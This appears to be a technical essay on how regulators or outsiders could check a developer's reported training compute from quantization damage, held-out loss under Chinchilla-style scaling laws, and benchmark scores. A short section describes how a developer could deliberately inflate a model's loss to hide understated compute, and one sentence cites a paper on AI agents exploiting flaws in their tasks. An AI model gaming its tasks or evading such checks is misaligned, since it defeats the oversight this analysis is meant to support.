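Suppose an outsider rounds the example model's weights to 4 bits and its loss rises by 0.20, so it gives the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability than before. Ouyang and colleagues' formula converts this rise into 12 trillion training tokens, the reported number. But interpolating for 100 billion parameters in their table of the tokens needed to reach a given rise in loss gives about 21 trillion. The table seems to use a separate fit for each precision. The two token counts imply 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

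The measurement would also have to be very precise. By the formula, 16.7 trillion tokens would raise the loss by 0.24 instead of 0.20, and a change in the learning rate could easily hide that difference. Both loss figures are extrapolated from runs of at most 206 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the reported total. Ouyang and colleagues fitted formulas of the same form to Llama and Qwen models, but that tests whether known token counts predict damage. None of these studies measures the error in estimating token counts from damage, so no method of reading training length from the weights has been validated on frontier models.

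Industry practice is a cruder guide to the token count but probably a more dependable one. The recent models in the table, together with Qwen3, used between 4 and 36 trillion tokens, a factor of 3 on either side of the reported 12 trillion. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on that many tokens would take 2.4 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The factor of 3 comes from a handful of disclosures and isn't a measured error. The range may also become harder to update, because Zhang, Tong and colleagues found no published token total for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B, although anyone can download the weights of all three.

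## Does the held-out loss fit the claimed parameters and tokens?

An outsider who has counted a model's parameters can measure its held-out loss and use a scaling law to work out how many training tokens would explain it. The best-known law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the held-out loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Some developers call this log-perplexity. A loss of 1.85 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 16 per cent.

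The formula adds three sources of error. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss from using only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training on only D tokens. Both shrink as N and D grow, but ever more slowly. The five constants (E, A, B, α and β) come from fitting the formula to trained models.

Two sets of constants are in use for the same Chinchilla experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the original fit from data points they extracted from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Besiroglu and colleagues could not recover the published law and found the Chinchilla paper's claims inconsistent with the setup it described. Their refit gives different constants, especially for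 the data term.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### Testing the example model

To run the test, an outsider collects text published after the model's training ended, so that the model can't have memorised it, and measures the base model's loss on it. They put the claimed parameters and tokens into the formula and compare its prediction with the measurement. For 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the predictions are

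original: 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.089 = 1.853

refit: 1.817 + 0.072 + 0.034 = 1.923

More training tokens would lower these figures only slightly:

| Training tokens (trillions) | Predicted loss, original | Predicted loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (reported) | 1.853 | 1.923 |
| 16.7 (at the European threshold) | 1.845 | 1.920 |
| 36 (three times the report) | 1.830 | 1.912 |
| Unlimited | 1.764 | 1.889 |

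Tripling the tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.024 with the original constants and by 0.011 with the refitted ones. Going from 12 to 16.7 trillion tokens, the increase that matters for the threshold, lowers it by 0.008 or 0.004. An outsider would be looking for that change, but the two sets of constants predict losses that differ by 0.070 for the same model, about nine times the larger of those drops.

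The disagreement is worse when the formula is solved for the number of tokens:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

If the measured loss were 1.923, the refit would give about 12 trillion tokens, as reported. The original constants would give 1.5 trillion, which implies 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of the reported compute. If the measured loss were 1.853, the original constants would support the report, but the refit would give no token count, because under its constants a model of this size can't get below 1.889 however long it trains.

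The loss also doesn't show whether a model had extra tokens or extra parameters. With the original constants, increasing either one by 39 per cent lowers the loss by about 0.008. The test therefore depends on an exact parameter count, which is available only when the weights are available.

### How an error in the loss grows

The formula for D shows why such small differences matter. Call the data term t, so that t = B/D^β. Once N is known, E and the parameter term are fixed, and any error in the loss falls entirely on t. If the measured loss is too low by δ, or the law's prediction is too high by δ, the outsider will overestimate the number of tokens by a factor of

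(t / (t − δ))^(1/β)

For small errors this is roughly e^(δ/βt). In the example, t is only 0.089 or 0.034, so an error that is tiny relative to the whole loss can be a large share of t.

| Error in the loss (δ) | Tokens overestimated by a factor of, original | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 0.03 | 4.3 | about 300 |
| 0.04 | 8.3 | no finite answer |

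A loss that is too high by 0.02 causes a smaller error, underestimating the token count by a factor of 2.1 with the original constants or 3.5 with the refit. The implied compute is off by the same factor, because compute is 6ND and N is known. Settling the example requires a factor below 1.4, so the total error in the loss would have to be less than about 0.008 with the original constants or 0.004 with the refit, which is 0.4 or 0.2 per cent of the loss.

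An outsider can measure held-out loss precisely enough for this check. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 2.5 and the tokens are independent, the random error in the average over ten million tokens is about 0.0008. Tokens aren't quite independent, which makes the error larger, but adding more text reduces it.

The scaling law is much less precise. Bryant and Liu tested the Chinchilla formula on five published sets of training runs. In each set, they fitted the constants to the runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of the roughly 10 per cent that used the most. The typical error was 2.3 per cent on the Chinchilla study's own runs and ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent across the five sets. For the example model, 2.3 per cent is an error of about 0.043. With the original constants, an error that size could mean overestimating the number of tokens by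 a factor of 10 or underestimating it by a factor of 4. With the refitted constants, an error that size in the wrong direction exceeds the whole data term. Bryant and Liu's own formula usually predicted better. Its errors were smaller than the best competing formula's by a median factor of 1.5, but the test needs a much larger improvement.

These were also short extrapolations, from small training runs to runs that used somewhat more compute and the same methods. The example is far outside the range of most studies. Li and colleagues found that only 13 of the 51 papers trained models above 2 billion parameters, and that the longest training runs used about 400 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the example's reported total. Researchers don't agree on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

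At that distance, even the rounding of β matters. The original value is usually quoted as 0.28. If the exact value were 0.285, the predicted loss for the example would fall by 0.012, as much as it would from training on about 20 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion.

The test works better on short training runs, where t is larger. Suppose the developer had reported 0.5 trillion tokens for the same model, and so 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The predicted loss would be higher than for 12 trillion tokens, by 0.13 with the original constants and 0.075 with the refit. A law with an error of 0.04 could detect an understatement that large. At 0.5 trillion tokens, such an error would change the token estimate by a factor of at most 2.1 with the original constants or 3.5 with the refit. As developers have moved to runs of 10 trillion tokens or more, the test has become much less able to distinguish one long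 run from another.

### How fitting choices change the law

Other scaling-law results disagree, as the original constants and the refit do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* concluded in 2020 that a developer who uses ten times as many parameters should use about 5.5 times as much data. Two years later, the Chinchilla study recommended ten times as much. Li and colleagues describe work by Porian and colleagues (2024) that traced the gap to four causes: how long the learning rate warms up at the start of training, how it falls later, which parameters count towards N, and other training settings. Porian and colleagues could reproduce both results by changing these.

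The two studies also used different formulas. The 2020 law has no E, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as models and data grow. Its parameter and data terms interact, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them. Both formulas may fit small models well but predict different losses for a model with 100 billion parameters. An outsider who tries only one formula will miss this source of error.

A paper's law may look suitable but be impossible to check. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 45 fitted a numerical law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied their analysis code and 17 supplied the scores or saved models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points had fewer than 50, and some as few as four. Li and colleagues also fitted their own laws and found that such choices could change the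 conclusions.

A sensible regulator would repeat the estimate with every defensible fit and report the whole range. For the example model, the lowest estimate so far is 1.5 trillion tokens, and some combinations of measured loss and constants give no finite estimate.

### What has to match

According to Bryant and Liu, scaling-law constants hold only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. An outsider who applies the Chinchilla constants to a new model will probably violate all three conditions, and will usually use a different tokenizer and test text.

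Differences in tokenizer are the easiest to correct for. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict, so the loss per token falls even if the model is no better. If the example's tokenizer produced 10 per cent more tokens from the same text than the one used for the original constants, an equally good model would have a loss of about 1.68 instead of 1.85. This 0.17 difference is more than twenty times the 0.008 difference in loss between the reported token count and the threshold.

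Bits per byte removes the problem by spreading the total loss over the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing the loss per token by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits, and dividing again by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. If a token covers 4.3 bytes on average, a loss of 1.85 per token is 0.62 bits per byte. With the finer tokenizer, a loss of 1.68 gives the same 0.62. But the Chinchilla constants are for loss per token, so an outsider would have to convert the result back, using the number of tokens DeepMind's tokenizer would have produced. The training data needs the same conversion. If the model's tokenizer produces 10 per cent more tokens than DeepMind's for the same text, the example's 12 trillion tokens would be 10.9 trillion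 by DeepMind's count.

Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences between test texts. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and much computer code is easier than either, so every text has its own E. The constants describe the text the original researchers used, so an outsider who measures the loss on recent news articles has no reason to expect an E of 1.69 or 1.82. Using the original researchers' test text only partly solves the problem, because a newer model may have trained on it.

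The quality of the training data is harder to handle. A developer can lower the loss on a given text by training on more text like it, or by filtering out text that teaches the model little. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had trained on different data, Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. Models needed 12 times less compute to reach the same performance with the newest data than with the oldest, and 3.7 times less with the newest designs than with the oldest. The runs were tiny, at up to 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models. Still, an outsider testing the example for a factor of 1.4 can't ignore a variable whose effect may be several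 times larger.

A better architecture also lowers the loss. Li and colleagues cite one study in which architectural improvements changed only E and another that suggests they change more than E. If a new design lowered E by 0.024, an outsider using the old constants would conclude that the model had trained on three times as many tokens as it actually had.

For a mixture of experts, it isn't clear whether N should be the active or the total parameter count. With the original constants, Kimi K2's reported 15.5 trillion tokens give a predicted loss of 1.88 if N is its 32.6 billion active parameters and 1.81 if N is its total of 1.04 trillion. The difference is nearly as large as the whole data term. Some researchers have fitted separate laws that include the number of experts, but these have more constants to estimate.

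The learning-rate schedule matters because the loss usually drops when the rate falls at the end of training. A model saved before that point looks undertrained compared with one saved after it, even if both have processed almost the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues list several studies in which changing the schedule greatly affected the fitted scaling law. As with quantization damage, an outsider would need information from the developer, in this case a description of the schedule.

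Finally, the scaling law predicts the loss of a base model. If the developer has released only a post-trained version, a regulator would need to ask for the base model and evidence that the released model was made from it.

### A reference family

An outsider can avoid most of these mismatches by fitting new constants instead of borrowing them. They would take a family of models whose parameters, tokens and data are known, measure each model's loss on the same fresh text in bits per byte, and fit the formula to the results. They would then measure the suspect model on that text and compare its loss with what the formula predicts for its claimed parameters and tokens. This way, E is estimated for the text used in the test, and losses are comparable across tokenizers.

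Ivanov shows in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that measuring held-out loss is practical. Ivanov measured the loss, corrected for tokenizer, of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The test text was newer than any of the models' training data and came in three mixes, each drawn from three datasets: web text, code and miscellaneous material. Losses were strongly correlated across the mixes but sometimes less so across individual datasets, which suggests that a regulator should use several kinds of text. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on the machine.

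Ivanov related the losses to benchmark scores, not to compute. Plotting loss against compute would also require each model's token count, which developers don't always publish. And because the models come from different developers, differences in data and methods would scatter the points around the curve.

A family of models trained with a single recipe would have less scatter. Two of the sets that Bryant and Liu used come close to this. Farseer is the largest open set trained with a single recipe at modern scale, and the set by Gadre and colleagues includes models trained on up to about 640 tokens per parameter, well past the example's 120. But the Chinchilla formula's prediction errors on these sets were still 2.2 and 3.7 per cent, despite the single recipe. A better-matched family would remove the bias from borrowed constants, but on this evidence the error would still be several times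 too large to settle the example.

Researchers can keep reference runs affordable by getting several finished models from each one. They hold the learning rate constant for most of the run, branch off at several points, and lower the rate briefly on each branch. Bryant and Liu did this in three of their own experiments. A reference run with one hundredth of the example's reported compute would take about 50,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, or roughly $100,000 at $2 an hour.

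The data requirement is harder to meet. A family trained on public text would show how the suspect model compares with public methods, but not whether a low loss came from better data or more tokens. To separate the two, the family would have to use the developer's own data and recipe. The developer probably already has similar smaller models, since Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could ask for those models and measure their loss itself. The developer would still supply the token counts, but it is harder to fake consistent counts across a whole series of models than to fake a single figure.

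### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer that has understated its compute wants its model's loss to look high, which is easy to arrange. In a LessWrong comment, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

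A subtler change would be enough to hide the 0.008 gap in loss between 12 and 16.7 trillion tokens. Suppose the example model reserved 1 per cent of its probability at every step for a token that never occurs in real text. Its loss would rise by −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, and customers would notice no difference if the service blocked that token. Someone with the weights could detect this by checking which tokens receive probability. Extra training on unusual text just before release would be harder to recognise, and its effect on the loss could look like an ordinary result of the developer's choice of data.

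### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

In late 2026 two leading developers published loss figures for their closed models. OpenAI was the first. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more about the company's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss.

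OpenAI's curve shows the loss of the base versions of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

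Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Two indices of general capability show no matching acceleration. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long answer, which the base model's loss doesn't measure.

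A steeper fall in loss may reflect better methods as well as more training compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. If that is right, methods and compute both contributed to the drop, and the loss curve doesn't show how much came from each.

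Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 3 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, the loss per token of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.94. That would hide more than a year of progress at the earlier pace. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is a small sample.

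Comparing developers is harder still because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token and would appear closer to any fixed limit than equally good OpenAI models. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Measuring loss in bits per byte adjusts for it, but only if both developers use the same text.

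Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, running from the first Claude to its latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

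An outsider can't work out a model's training compute from either curve, because both plot loss against time. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but would have liked to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. To use the formula in this section, an outsider would need the parameters and tokens behind each point. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but a single upper limit for most of the models isn't enough to calibrate a curve.

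Borrowing constants from elsewhere doesn't help. The Chinchilla study's E, at 1.69 or 1.82, is far above every loss that OpenAI reports, so by those constants even GPT-3.5 would be impossible. E differs because OpenAI's code is much more predictable per token than the text in the Chinchilla study. An outsider would have to guess the E of OpenAI's codebase, and the compute estimate depends heavily on that guess. With the study's original exponents and the best split of compute C between parameters and tokens, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^−0.154. A drop in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would then take about 2.5 times as much compute if E were 0.5, and about 28 times as much if E were 0.7.

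Both estimates also assume that methods and data stayed the same from one model to the next. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year apart. GPT-5.5 may have needed about as much compute as GPT-4.5, or much less.

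## Do the benchmark scores fit the claimed compute?

Few developers publish their models' loss, but nearly all publish benchmark scores, and anyone with API access can rerun the tests. An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from these scores, as Epoch AI does for its database, by fitting a curve to models whose compute is known and reading off the compute that matches the scores.

Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, accuracy rose by about 17 points. The newest models the analysis names came out in January 2025. With a slope of s points per tenfold increase, the inversion is

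implied compute = reported compute × 10^((score − expected score) / s)

Suppose the GPQA curve gives 42 per cent for the example model's reported 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model scores 48. The curve rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the 6-point gap implies 10^(6/12), or about 3.2, times the reported compute. That is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. Tripling the compute raises the expected score by only 5.7 points on GPQA and 8.1 on MATH. The 1.4-fold increase that would take the example over the threshold raises them by 1.7 and 2.4 points.

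Models trained with the same compute differ by much more than that. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures, and they scored 22, 39 and 58 per cent on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to about a 130-fold difference in compute. GPQA scores vary less, but DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both scored 42 per cent even though Nemotron took 18 times as much compute.

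Even the "known" compute is uncertain. For Llama 3 70B, the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hardware estimate gives 9.8 × 10^24, and Epoch AI lists a figure in between.

Both tests are also useful only over a limited range. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA. OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 81 per cent on MATH Level 5 in September 2024. Once every new model scores close to 100 per cent on a test, its scores can no longer be used to distinguish between different amounts of compute.

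### Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed models

Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks available for a model, which reduces the influence of any one benchmark. It tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
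|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
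| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Seven estimates are a small sample, but two are for models much like the example. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B are dense models that took a little less than 10^25 FLOP, and the procedure put both above that figure. A regulator who relied on these estimates would have suspected two developers whose models were below the threshold.

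In January 2025 Epoch AI used the method to estimate the undisclosed training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a comparison of Chinese models with those from elsewhere. It kept these estimates out of its original dataset because they were more speculative than most of its others. They made no noticeable difference to the comparison, which concerned long-run trends.

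Epoch AI's later list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and labels both "low-precision". If both estimates were five times too high, the true figures would be 7.6 and 7.2 × 10^24, both below the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

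Epoch AI did not use the method for models such as o1 that reason at length before answering, because the relationship between their scores and training compute may be different. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the comparison models and so had probably needed less compute than the method would have estimated from its scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A median over benchmarks works only if the models have taken similar tests, and developers keep moving to harder ones as the old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

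score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, models one, two and three units above the difficulty should score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The formula represents saturation by making each further unit add less to the score.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. A model that took only old tests can be compared with one that took only new tests, because models that took some of each show how much harder the new tests are. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use compute in the fit, so comparing the fitted capabilities with compute isn't circular.

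The current version of the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero and the highest achievable score is one. The adjustment for the highest achievable score can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 per cent of the problems in its first three tiers. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest.

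To relate capability to training compute F, Ho and colleagues use

capability = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Llama models gave estimates for k of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. These families were used because Meta trained the models within each one by the same recipe. The original purpose was to measure how methods improved over time, but an outsider could solve the same equation for the compute, F. An error of δ in the capability or in b would then multiply the compute estimate by e^(δ/k).

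On Epoch AI's published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. They are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 points. A tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to about 9 points, a threefold increase to about 4.4, and the example's 1.4-fold increase to about 1.3. GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which is about as wide as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

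The index helps with saturation and with the luck of a single test, but an outsider still has to guess b for the suspect model. If they use the same b as for GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula can give the wrong answer. GPT-4o mini has a capability of 1.66 and GPT-4 has 1.60, so the formula gives GPT-4o mini 1.4 times GPT-4's compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The real figure is almost certainly much lower, because GPT-4o mini is a small model that OpenAI sold as a cheap alternative. OpenAI's methods had improved in the 16 months between the two models, and the formula counts that improvement as compute.

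A single number also does not show specialisation. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a developer concentrates on the skills that most benchmarks test, its models will appear to have used more training compute than they did.

### Do scores follow compute predictably?

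All these inversions assume that scores rise smoothly with compute, which researchers dispute. The best recent evidence in favour comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute C with the formula

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

If a tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, successive tenfold increases would raise accuracy from 25 per cent to 50, then 71, then 84.

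They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error on 12 popular benchmarks was 2 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave larger errors, because the errors of the two steps compounded.

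If GPQA scores were equally predictable, an error of 2 points would change the implied compute by a factor of 1.5, close to the 1.4 needed to settle the example. But Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with one recipe and held the ratio of tokens to parameters constant for this fit. When they replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with general web text alone, scores on the code and mathematics tests fell to chance. So two developers could truthfully report the same compute for models with very different mathematics scores. The largest runs were also about 180 times smaller than the run in the example, and none of the models had gone through post-training.

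Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as pretraining loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment could also alter the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

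Benchmark scores are hard to predict from compute partly because of how multiple-choice tests are scored. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions across five model families. For about 90 per cent of the questions on one science test, the probability the model gave to the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75). When they measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

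Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 30 per cent, but also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 15 to 35 per cent. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it has learned something about the correct answer. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. An outsider with the weights could avoid some of this noise by recording the probability of the correct answer instead of the accuracy.

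The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data the same, and they too warn that their curves apply only to a particular mixture. An outsider checking another company's model usually doesn't know what data it trained on, so Lourie and colleagues' results seem the better guide here. The developer's own smaller models, which a regulator might request for the loss check, would come closer to the conditions Krajewski and colleagues tested.

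### Truthful reports with surprisingly high scores

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can raise a benchmark score without extra compute. Developers try to remove these questions by searching for matching text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit flaws in their tasks, cites research showing that paraphrased questions get past these searches. Contamination can also come from training sets derived from a benchmark without copying it word for word.

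*FineVision* (2025) measured how much benchmark images in the training data raise the scores of models that read images. In three widely used training sets, 2 to 3 per cent of the images also appeared in common benchmarks. Removing those images lowered average scores by 2.7 to 3.7 points, and by 1.6 points for the researchers' own, cleaner dataset. If GPQA scores were inflated by 1.6 to 3.7 points, the implied compute would be 1.4 to 2 times too high, which would be enough to put the example model on the wrong side of the threshold.

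Developers can also raise scores legitimately by training models on the kind of task a benchmark uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models with known token counts, estimating training compute as 6ND. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The remaining difference between old and new models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

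Two further experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them about the same advantage the newer ones had had, and then fine-tuning all the models removed it. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The underlying questions were the same, so the newer models had probably become better at the format and had not simply memorised the answers.

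A regulator with the weights could apply the same correction to the example model before comparing it with a reference curve, but would also need to apply it to the models behind the curve. For the example model, three passes over the mathematics material, some 200 million tokens, would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/20,000 of the model's reported training compute and would cost roughly $500 at the prices assumed above.

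However, the choice of practice material can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the material. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then answers each benchmark question repeatedly and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. The model never sees the benchmark's correct answers, and using a different example changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

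Wang and Heckel applied this to versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that various researchers had trained further. In the published results, these versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had practised, the gap almost disappeared. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developer had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can produce lasting gains in reasoning.

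Distillation of this kind is therefore harder to correct for than familiarity with a test. The student model's score partly reflects the teacher's training compute, which the developer may leave out of its report. Google, for example, distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's tests of the September 2024 versions, Flash scored 58 per cent on MATH Level 5 and Pro scored 67 per cent. A truthful report of Flash's own training compute could look far too low for that score. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they related capability to compute, and anyone building a reference curve should do the same. But an outsider who doesn't know whether the model being checked is distilled can only ask the developer.

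### Scores that are too low

A model can also score below its ability because of how it is tested. In Epoch AI's GPQA results, Yi-1.5-34B scored 6 per cent, although guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to models misinterpreting the question format. A curve fitted to such results would be too low in that range, so ordinary models would appear to have used more compute than they did.

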